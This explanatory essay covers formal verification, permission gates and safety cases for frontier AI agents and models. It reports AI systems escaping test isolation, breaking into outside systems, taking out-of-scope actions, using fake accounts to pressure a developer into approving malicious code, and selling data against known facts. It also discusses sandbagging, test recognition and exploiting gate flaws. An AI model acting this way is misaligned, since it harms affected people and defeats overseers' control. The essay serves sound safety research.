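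EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls its approach learning assurance, which requires developers to justify their data, the training process and the claim that the network will work on new inputs. EASA's first concept paper, from 2021, covered AI that assists people, and a second, from 2024, added AI that works in a team with them. EASA's project with Collins Aerospace investigated which learning assurance objectives formal methods could support. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI and opened a consultation that ran until February 2026. The concept papers are guidance, so until final rules apply, developers have to agree with EASA on how to certify each product.

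The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly developing a more detailed process, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. It adds steps for data and training to the established rules for aircraft systems and concentrates on networks that stop learning before they enter service. DO-178C would still apply to the conventional software around the network, so an aircraft with both would need a hybrid argument.

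## What can be proved around a frontier AI model

The developers of a frontier AI model can try to prove properties of the model's behaviour, of the software and hardware that run it, or of a single output, such as a program or a plan. Proofs about behaviour so far cover only tiny models. Proofs about software now cover whole libraries, and developers can check an output in the same way regardless of the size of the model that produced it.

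### The model's behaviour

A transformer with fixed parameters is a mathematical function, so one way to prove a statement about it is to try every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers small enough for this, with one layer, that had learned to output the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has too many inputs to try, since there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

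Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by first working out how the networks compute their answers, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Their networks give the most weight to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore compare numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096 (counting order), instead of going through every list, provided a larger number always gets enough extra weight over a smaller one. Nobody has to trust the explanation, because the proof also calculates how far the network departs from it. A poor explanation weakens the bound on the network's accuracy but doesn't make it false.

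The team trained networks from 151 random starting points and compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle to larger networks was the part of the parameters that the explanation treats as noise. A proof has to cover the case where these small errors combine in the worst possible way. If each layer could double the error, 50 layers could multiply it by about 10¹⁵, which would make the bound useless.

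In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer, which are simpler than transformers. The networks combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. The proofs ran three times faster than trying every input, and they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

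The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have about 70,000 parameters, and the proofs about them cover only tiny changes to individual photographs. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 14 million times as large.

Even with better proof methods, a proof requires an exactly defined property. The largest number in a list and the product of two rearrangements have exact definitions. But no formula defines a pedestrian, and for the same reason, none defines "gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon".

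Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raises a more general objection based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev concludes that developers can't patch a language model "and then expect to be OK forever" (NIST, 2026). He says they should keep searching for weaknesses until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have.

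That is good advice for safeguards that developers can only test. But Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular model. A model with fixed parameters and a maximum input length has finitely many inputs, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle any precise question about its outputs. The practical obstacles are the number of inputs and the lack of a precise question.

### The software and hardware that run the model

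A model runs on ordinary software that loads its parameters, schedules requests and passes its answers on. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to the agenda, AI agents may act in ways that people can't fully monitor, and may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on. It predicts that verification will secure many of the vulnerable components but won't remove every risk. Cost used to be the main objection to verification, but the proofs that Anthropic obtained for 123 libraries have weakened that objection considerably.

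One target is inference serving, the software that answers users' requests to a model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. Several customers often share one graphics processor, so a fault could reveal one customer's data to another or stop the service for everyone. A simple specification of isolation is:

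for every request *x* from one customer, and any two requests *y* and *y′* from another, the reply to *x* is the same whether the server also handles *y* or *y′*.

Engineers can state this property without defining good or bad answers, so it is a much easier target than the model's behaviour. It can still be too strict. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Floating-point addition rounds each result, so a different order can change the last digits of a sum and occasionally a word of the reply. Engineers then have to fix the order of the additions or prove a weaker property. The specification also leaves out timing, as seL4's confidentiality proof does.

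RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an entire facility along these lines to protect models from the most capable state attackers. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts. Data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, connect some of them, and formally verified protocols govern what crosses the boundaries. Each component would have as few features as possible, which also leaves less to verify.

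RAND thinks operators could build such a data centre now with proven technology. Its software would be fixed, its connections limited and physical access restricted, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

The model's answers have to leave the building, and an attacker inside could hide stolen parameters in them. If the parameters take up one terabyte and a verified component limits outgoing traffic to 10 kilobytes per second, sending all of them would take more than three years. The limit is easy to state and prove, but it wouldn't stop someone from training a similar model on the answers.

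All these proofs assume that the model can reach the outside world only through the channels the engineers have modelled. In 2026, AI models got past isolation that their developers relied on during testing, as Taylor reports in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). An assurance case therefore has to list isolation as a claim with its own evidence, rather than assume it. This evidence has to differ from the evidence for an assumption such as a dry road in a braking proof, because a capable agent working towards a goal may search for and find the one connection that nobody modelled. A thousand ordinary runs without an escape are weak evidence that it won't, so testers have to try to break the isolation themselves.

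### A permission check for an agent

Suppose a phone company uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent can call tools that read a customer's record, restore a suspended line, sell extra data or send an email. The company's software also has an account-deletion tool, which the agent must never use. Engineers put a small program, the gate, between the agent and the tools. The gate executes a call only if the tool is on a list of permitted tools.

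The proof is a short induction. At the start, the agent has made no forbidden call. At each step, the gate either refuses the proposed call or executes a permitted one, so the agent has still made no forbidden call. As in runtime assurance, the proof still holds after retraining, and it also holds if an attacker manipulates the model.

The guarantee depends on how the engineers connect the gate. Huang's two conditions are that every relevant call must pass through the gate and that the gate must check the information in force when the call runs. The tool list must also describe what the tools can actually do. If one permitted tool runs arbitrary scripts, the agent can use it to delete an account without calling the forbidden tool.

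A gate can also enforce some rules that depend on earlier events. The phone company bans the agent from restoring a line after the line's record shows an ended contract. This rule is about the agent's future calls, which the gate can't check in advance. Huang rewrites it as an equivalent rule about the past: whenever the agent restores a line, no earlier record has shown an ended contract. The gate can check this if it keeps the history. But it checks only the record, so if the record is out of date, the agent can restore a line whose contract has ended.

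A gate can't enforce some other rules because it can only block calls. For example, "Run a diagnostic after every repair" requires an action, and blocking calls can't make the agent take it.

Permitted calls can also do harm. In one of Huang's recorded runs, the agent read twice that a customer had data left and told the customer so. It then sold the customer extra data, which would have been justified only if the data had run out. Selling data was a permitted action, and the gate in the example would have let it through.

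Huang proposes a further check for such cases. A program tracks the facts in the agent's context and which of them later information has contradicted. It accepts an action only if none of the facts the action depends on have been contradicted. This would block the sale, provided the program correctly extracts the facts and reasons from the conversation, but no proof guarantees that it will. Even then, someone could mislead the agent with carefully selected true facts.

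The assurance case for the agent would therefore need several kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The gate never executes a forbidden call | Proof |
| Every call passes through the gate | Review of the installation and attempts to bypass it |
| No permitted tool can do what a forbidden one does | Analysis of each tool |
| Customer records are up to date | Audits |
| Permitted calls are harmless | Tests and monitoring |

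The last row is the hardest. The benchmark flagged 231 of Huang's 456 recorded runs. A rule checker, a simplified version of the check on reasons and a monitor raised that number to 407. Some flags may be false alarms, and Huang warns that the other 49 runs may not have been compliant either. A gate for a single rule prevents only one of many possible failures.

### Outputs that carry their own proof

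Sometimes a user can check an answer without knowing anything about the system that produced it. If a model outputs 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633, one multiplication confirms that 8,633 isn't prime. The untrusted model does the harder work of finding the factors.

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to programs that an operating system receives from untrusted sources. In proof-carrying code, the operating system publishes a safety rule, such as a limit on which part of memory a program may read, and the program's author sends a proof that the program follows the rule. The operating system works out from the code what the proof must show, and runs the program only if the proof shows it. If someone tampers with the program, the operating system rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered code is safe.

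In their work on Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues had AI agents write the proofs. One of the properties proved was forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Lean checked each proof, so its validity didn't depend on the agents' honesty. Likewise in mathematics, Taylor mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems and supplied proofs that anyone can download and check in minutes.

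Plans can carry proofs too. Suppose a model has to supply 100 megawatt-hours of electricity as cheaply as possible. Plant A charges £40 per megawatt-hour but can supply at most 60, and plant B charges £70 without a limit. The model proposes 60 from A and 40 from B, for £5,200, and attaches this argument: if A supplies *a*, the total cost is

40*a* + 70(100 − *a*) = 7,000 − 30*a*,

and since *a* is at most 60, no plan can cost less than £5,200. The buyer can check this in seconds. For a real grid with thousands of plants, finding the best plan is much harder, but a similar argument can still be quick to check.

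The argument proves that the plan is the cheapest way to supply 100 megawatt-hours, but not that customers will need that amount or that plant A will be running. Most of what people ask of language models, such as medical advice or a meeting summary, has no specification that an output could be proved to meet. For outputs that act on the physical world, a checker needs a description of how the world will respond.

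### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to supply such a description in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

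The guarantee can be a probability. For a plan *π*, a world model *W* and an accepted risk *ε*, the verifier has to prove

P(harm | *π*, *W*) ≤ *ε*.

A "gatekeeper" then lets the AI system carry out only plans with a valid proof. This resembles the monitor in runtime assurance, which accepts an action only if the car can still stop. The gatekeeper approach is more ambitious, though, because a general-purpose AI system may require a model of an economy or a human body rather than a car's brakes.

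Andrew Dickson makes that objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats that worry people most involve systems too complex to model or measure precisely. Showing that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on people's bodies.

Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It can include a set of possibilities, and the verifier proves the bound for the worst of them. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, either of which is enough, and each fails to start with a probability between 1% and 3%. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is at most 0.09%. If they share a fuel line, the worst case is 3%. A modeller who is unsure about the fuel line can include both possibilities and report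 3%.

This works only for doubts that somebody has thought of. If nobody realises that the generators share a fuel line, the verifier will correctly prove 0.09%, and the hospital will rely on that figure even though it may be more than 30 times too low. A model that allows for everything, on the other hand, may leave no plan with an acceptable risk. The reply is therefore strongest where engineers already have good models, such as electronics or a power grid, and weakest for biology and human behaviour.

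In a comment on the essay, Steve Omohundro, who co-authored the framework, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems with much more mathematical skill. Stronger adversaries are a reason to want proofs, since attackers look for the rare inputs that random tests miss, but they don't make an accurate world model easier to build.

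Dickson doubted that AI would improve formal verification much before it became dangerous. By late 2026, AI systems had verified large amounts of real code, so that doubt now looks too pessimistic for software. Those results are weak evidence about verifying claims about the physical world, where the labour of writing proofs was never the main obstacle.

A separate difficulty is that nobody has a complete definition of harm. An AI system that optimises a plan may find one that meets every written condition but damages something the specification omits, as the braking specification omitted cyclists. Supporters answer that a system with a narrow task doesn't need a complete definition. A controller for a power grid needs limits on voltage, frequency and outages, and engineers have long experience with those.

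A specification can also compare the AI system's plan with doing nothing. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to that baseline. This avoids blaming the system for harm that would have happened anyway. But someone still has to list the harmful outcomes, and the baseline can be too easy to beat. If doing nothing carries a 50% chance of a blackout, a plan with a 45% chance passes, even if a better plan would reduce it to 1%.

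### How ARIA changed its programme

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

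By May 2026, ARIA had changed the plan for two reasons. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to developing verification tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time. ARIA now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build secure software, hardware and infrastructure.

The tools are for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One planned component is a database that accepts a claimed theorem only with a valid proof. Researchers are also seeking a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. ARIA also wants monitors that compare observations with the world model during operation. These could reveal some errors in the model, though not necessarily before those errors cause harm.

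The first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers can model the system much more precisely than they could model a hospital or an economy. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a £20 million call for projects that use AI to apply formal methods to cybersecurity, on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Keystone is one of the funded projects.

Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects that people will most need to check the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding research into how to review them. ARIA also wants proofs to remain convincing when one organisation passes them to another. A regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use. For a frontier AI model, that means linking the proof to particular parameters, software and permissions, and checking the link again whenever the developer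 changes any of them.

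## Whether a hybrid argument can carry a frontier AI safety case

A proof about one set of parameters, software and permissions supports only part of a safety case. The full case must support a conclusion about the model in use, including everything nobody can prove about it. Researchers began to work out how to argue such a case in 2024, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate as "nascent".

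### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how developers could argue that their AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause one, even if it tried or a user asked it to. If the model may be able to, the developer can argue that safeguards such as monitors, filters and isolation would stop it. If the model might also get past the safeguards, the developer has to argue that it can be trusted not to cause a catastrophe. The paper adds a fourth argument for much more powerful systems, which relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

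*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This matters because a model can do damage during training and testing, before any customer uses it.

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support with tests, but it stops holding as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack, so it has to rely on safeguards and trustworthiness.

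### Company reports and outside reviews

An early example of such an argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But METR (2026) later found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

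Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is more detailed. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder forms. The seventh claim, that the analysis of threats is sufficient, serves the same purpose as the side-claim that a car's hazard list is complete. Most of the claims are judgements of likelihood, in words such as "somewhat unlikely", so the argument is largely inductive.

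METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, which could fail as a reason for a more capable model. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions.

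METR had much more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

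卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote them then writes a dissent report, which identifies gaps and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. The research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The dissent report makes the search for defeaters part of the process, as Assurance 2.0 does. But these rules cover how to write a case and don't set a level of acceptable risk.

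### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require a safety case. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and that government bodies can check their claims. Companies must also report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

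The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it doesn't prescribe a safety case either. OpenAI uses one governance framework for both the Californian and the European law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and to some internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight.

A company could turn its documents under these laws into a safety case, but it could also comply with a list of policies and test results without an argument connecting them. UN Regulation 185, by contrast, requires a safety case from a manufacturer seeking approval for a driverless car.

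### A robot maker tries to reuse Google DeepMind's case

A car maker can buy a radar with a guarantee that holds under stated conditions. Barrett and colleagues investigated whether a company could use a frontier model in the same way, by including the developer's safety case in its own safety case. Over 12 weeks in 2026, a team of four played the safety experts and the decision-maker at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. In the scenario, RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

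Google DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. The case argues that Gemini 2.5 is not good enough at stealth, or at understanding its own situation, to cause severe harm in this way. The team found three obstacles to using it:

- The claim covers only use inside Google and relies on Google's oversight. RobotCorp would get the model without the oversight.
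- The team took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, a hundred times lower.
- Serious defeaters were still open. The tests were deliberately less realistic than real work, the human results used for comparison were noisy, and the tests included no measures against a model that underperforms on purpose.

In contract terms, RobotCorp cannot meet all the assumptions in Google DeepMind's case, and the case's guarantees do not cover everything RobotCorp needs. Barrett and colleagues also conclude that the "inability" case was really an argument about safeguards, because it depended on Google's oversight.

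The team then changed RobotCorp's plan to restrict the agent to product development, monitor the generated code, and limit the damage if harmful code reached a robot. The new claim was valid for three months, and any new version of the model had to pass a fresh assessment before it could merge code. Even so, 17 of the 18 defeaters the team had listed remained unresolved, including the possibility that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond. The team therefore changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in better controls and evidence.

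It also compared the case with British guidance on human insiders, and this exposed threats missing from the case, such as an agent that manipulates employees or helps a malicious employee. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component cases with conditions of use, known ways the model can fail, and test results in a form customers can use.

The trial was a role play. The team did not gather evidence that its new controls would work or compare their cost with the agent's benefits. One team member had also led an earlier critical review of the Google DeepMind case. The trial provides good reasons why this particular case does not transfer, but it cannot show that a better component case would also fail.

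### Where a contract can be written

A hybrid argument needs places where engineers can divide the system. They can attach a contract to the camera network in the braking system because it passes on a single number, the distance, whereas a language model can produce text about anything. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the model's behaviour varies with the prompt and that its supplier may update it outside the customer's control. Huang defines a deployment as a combination of model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment. A change to any of these can change what the agent does, so a contract tested with one combination may not hold for another.

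However, many of an agent's actions have to pass through a narrow interface, such as a tool call, a network packet or a change to a program. RobotCorp could attach a contract to the robot instead of the agent, requiring that the arm never move faster than 250 mm/s when someone is within a metre of it. Engineers could then verify a small speed limiter, regardless of who or what wrote the rest of the software. Zheng and colleagues recommend explicit interfaces of this kind, which also specify units, how long information stays valid and how a component reports that something is unknown. They point out that such a contract records what a learned component should do but doesn't by itself guarantee that the component will do it.

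The agent's advice to an employee has no comparable interface, because a person can act on it in ways that no contract lists. The system therefore divides well where the agent acts through machines but not where it acts through people.

### What the model itself guarantees

Even with a good interface, someone has to specify what the contract requires of the model. The RobotCorp team found Google DeepMind's term "basic situational awareness" too vague to determine which test results would refute a claim that used it.

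One solution is to require no guarantee about the model's behaviour, because the proof about a permission gate holds for any sequence of calls the model might propose. This is the strongest form of hybrid argument for a frontier model, but it covers only harm that the gate can detect.

For other harm, developers can state a statistical guarantee, for example that an expert panel would find dangerous help in at most one conversation in 1,000. Developers can test this, although the test measures the panel's opinion rather than actual danger. The rate may also be far too high for severe harm, since a billion conversations could include a million with dangerous help.

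### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Unlike a camera network, a frontier model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Barrett and colleagues rate this possibility as a serious open defeater for Google DeepMind's inability argument. If the model deliberately does badly on a test, its low score underestimates what it can do in another setting.

Good behaviour in tests is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The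 newer models should also behave better in use if training improved them, but they might not if they recognised the test.

Passing 3,000 random tests would normally support a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. But if the model recognised 90% of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 300 provide evidence about real use. The bound then rises to 1%, and it holds only if those 300 are a random sample of real tasks.

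Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real tasks. OpenAI's guidelines also call for tracking whether models recognise tests and adapt to them. Anthropic says a limitation of its own report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Monitoring models in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it can't provide evidence about the first catastrophe before it happens.

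Users also change their behaviour. A filter might block 99.9% of a fixed set of harmful requests, but once someone finds a wording that works and shares it, the next attacker may succeed every time. For deliberate attacks, developers can report how much effort skilled testers needed to find a weakness, which is useful evidence but not a failure rate. They can also limit a claim to a short period, as the RobotCorp team did. A hybrid argument assumes that test results carry over to use, and frontier models weaken that assumption more than the argument's other assumptions.

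### Whether the model and its safeguards fail together

The two-channel theorem multiplies the failure rate of one channel by the probability that the other has a fault. Suppose a model tries to send out confidential data in one task out of 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the gate has an exploitable flaw. The product is one in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the model makes the attempt equally often whether or not the gate has a flaw. A model that looks for flaws and acts only when it finds one breaks this assumption. If it makes the attempt in one task out of ten when a flaw exists, the probability of a leak is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is 100 times the original estimate. Tests with a sound gate would not reveal this, because the model would rarely make the attempt. Engineers can plant a flaw to see whether the model uses it, but the model may recognise that the flaw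 was planted.

The probability of a leak through the gate is still at most 1%, however the model behaves and however many tasks it performs, because the model can't get data through a gate that has no flaw. This bound is much weaker than one in 100,000, but it doesn't depend on the model's intentions.

Several untrusted safeguards can also fail together, as two braking channels can. Testing them together gives their combined failure rate for the attacks in the test, but attackers may use different ones. RobotCorp's case also required four protective properties to have no shared way of failing, which nobody had shown.

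### Whether verified parts withstand a capable model

A correct theorem stays true however capable the model is. If a gate refuses every address that isn't on its list, no model can send a packet through it to any other address, but a model can still look for a way around the gate.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes how its models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. The incident illustrates why isolation needs its own evidence. It is not evidence against formal verification, since OpenAI does not describe the controls as formally verified.

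People can also be part of the trusted base. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 used fake accounts in the AISI test to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. If an administrator can add addresses to the gate's list, an agent may try to persuade the administrator instead of attacking the gate. Barrett and colleagues extend this concern to the safety case itself, because an agent inside a company could distort the evidence or make the case too complicated for reviewers to understand.

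Developers can use capable models to attack a gate before relying on it. A successful attack is clear evidence of a flaw, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the model might have secretly held back. The proof still holds against a highly capable model, but its assumptions need much stronger evidence than they would for a braking system.

### Two claims about one agent

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a closed network and wants to support the claims that the agent cannot send data outside the network and that it will not cause catastrophic harm.

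The first claim can be precise: whatever the agent does, no data crosses the network's boundary. This covers every possible behaviour of the agent, so the company doesn't need to know how the agent was trained or what it wants. The argument could look like this:

| Subclaim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The gateway program forwards nothing to the outside | Proof |
| The compiled program matches the verified code | Proof on some platforms, otherwise tests |
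| The installed settings are the ones the proof covers | Automatic comparison and test packets |
| No other cable, wireless link or removable drive leads out | Inspection and attempts to break out |
| The hardware doesn't leak data, for example through timing | Tests and assumptions |
| Staff don't carry data out or open a connection | Procedures and audits |

Proof supports the central subclaim and part of the second. The others concern specific equipment and people. They still need to be checked, and the company can check most of them directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a wrong setting connected it to the open internet. Claude then gained unauthorised access to real systems. A proof about the gateway program alone would not have prevented this, but sending a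 test packet to an outside server would probably have revealed the connection.

Searching the records afterwards was harder. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious.

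A quick shutdown can limit the damage from a leak but can't show that a leak is impossible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including isolated environments for research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. An open connection of one gigabit per second could carry out more than four gigabytes in that time.

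The first claim also restricts what the agent can do. If the agent has to answer customers outside the network, the claim is false, and the company can claim only that data goes to approved recipients or leaves the network below a certain rate.

For the second claim, the company has to define a catastrophe and consider every way the agent might contribute to one:

| Subclaim | Main support |
|---|---|
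| The list of routes to catastrophe is complete | Expert judgement |
| The agent can't copy itself or stolen data out of the network | The argument for the first claim |
| The agent can't use forbidden tools | Proof, if every call passes through the gate |
| Machines stay within safe limits whatever code it writes | Proofs about limiters, and tests of the hardware |
| Its advice doesn't help anyone cause a catastrophe | Tests, filters and monitoring |
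| It doesn't manipulate people into causing one | Tests and monitoring |

Proof can close some of these routes, but not the last two. Huang proves that if two situations look identical to any automatic checker, and an action is acceptable in only one of them, the checker can't be right about both. For example, the same instructions for growing a virus could go to a vaccine researcher or to an attacker with a convincing cover story. Proving more about the checker won't help it distinguish these cases, though more information about the user may.

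Closing a route reduces the risk by at most that route's share. If a fifth of the risk came from data leaving the network, a perfect barrier would remove that fifth. The developer would need other evidence for its claim about the remaining four fifths, and tests alone could not show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. Suppose the developer wants the yearly chance of a catastrophe to be below one in 10,000 for an agent that performs a billion tasks a year. If every task carries the same risk, the risk per task has to be below one in 10 trillion. Supporting this at 95% confidence would take about 30 trillion representative tests without a catastrophe, and the agent would have to behave in them as it does in use.
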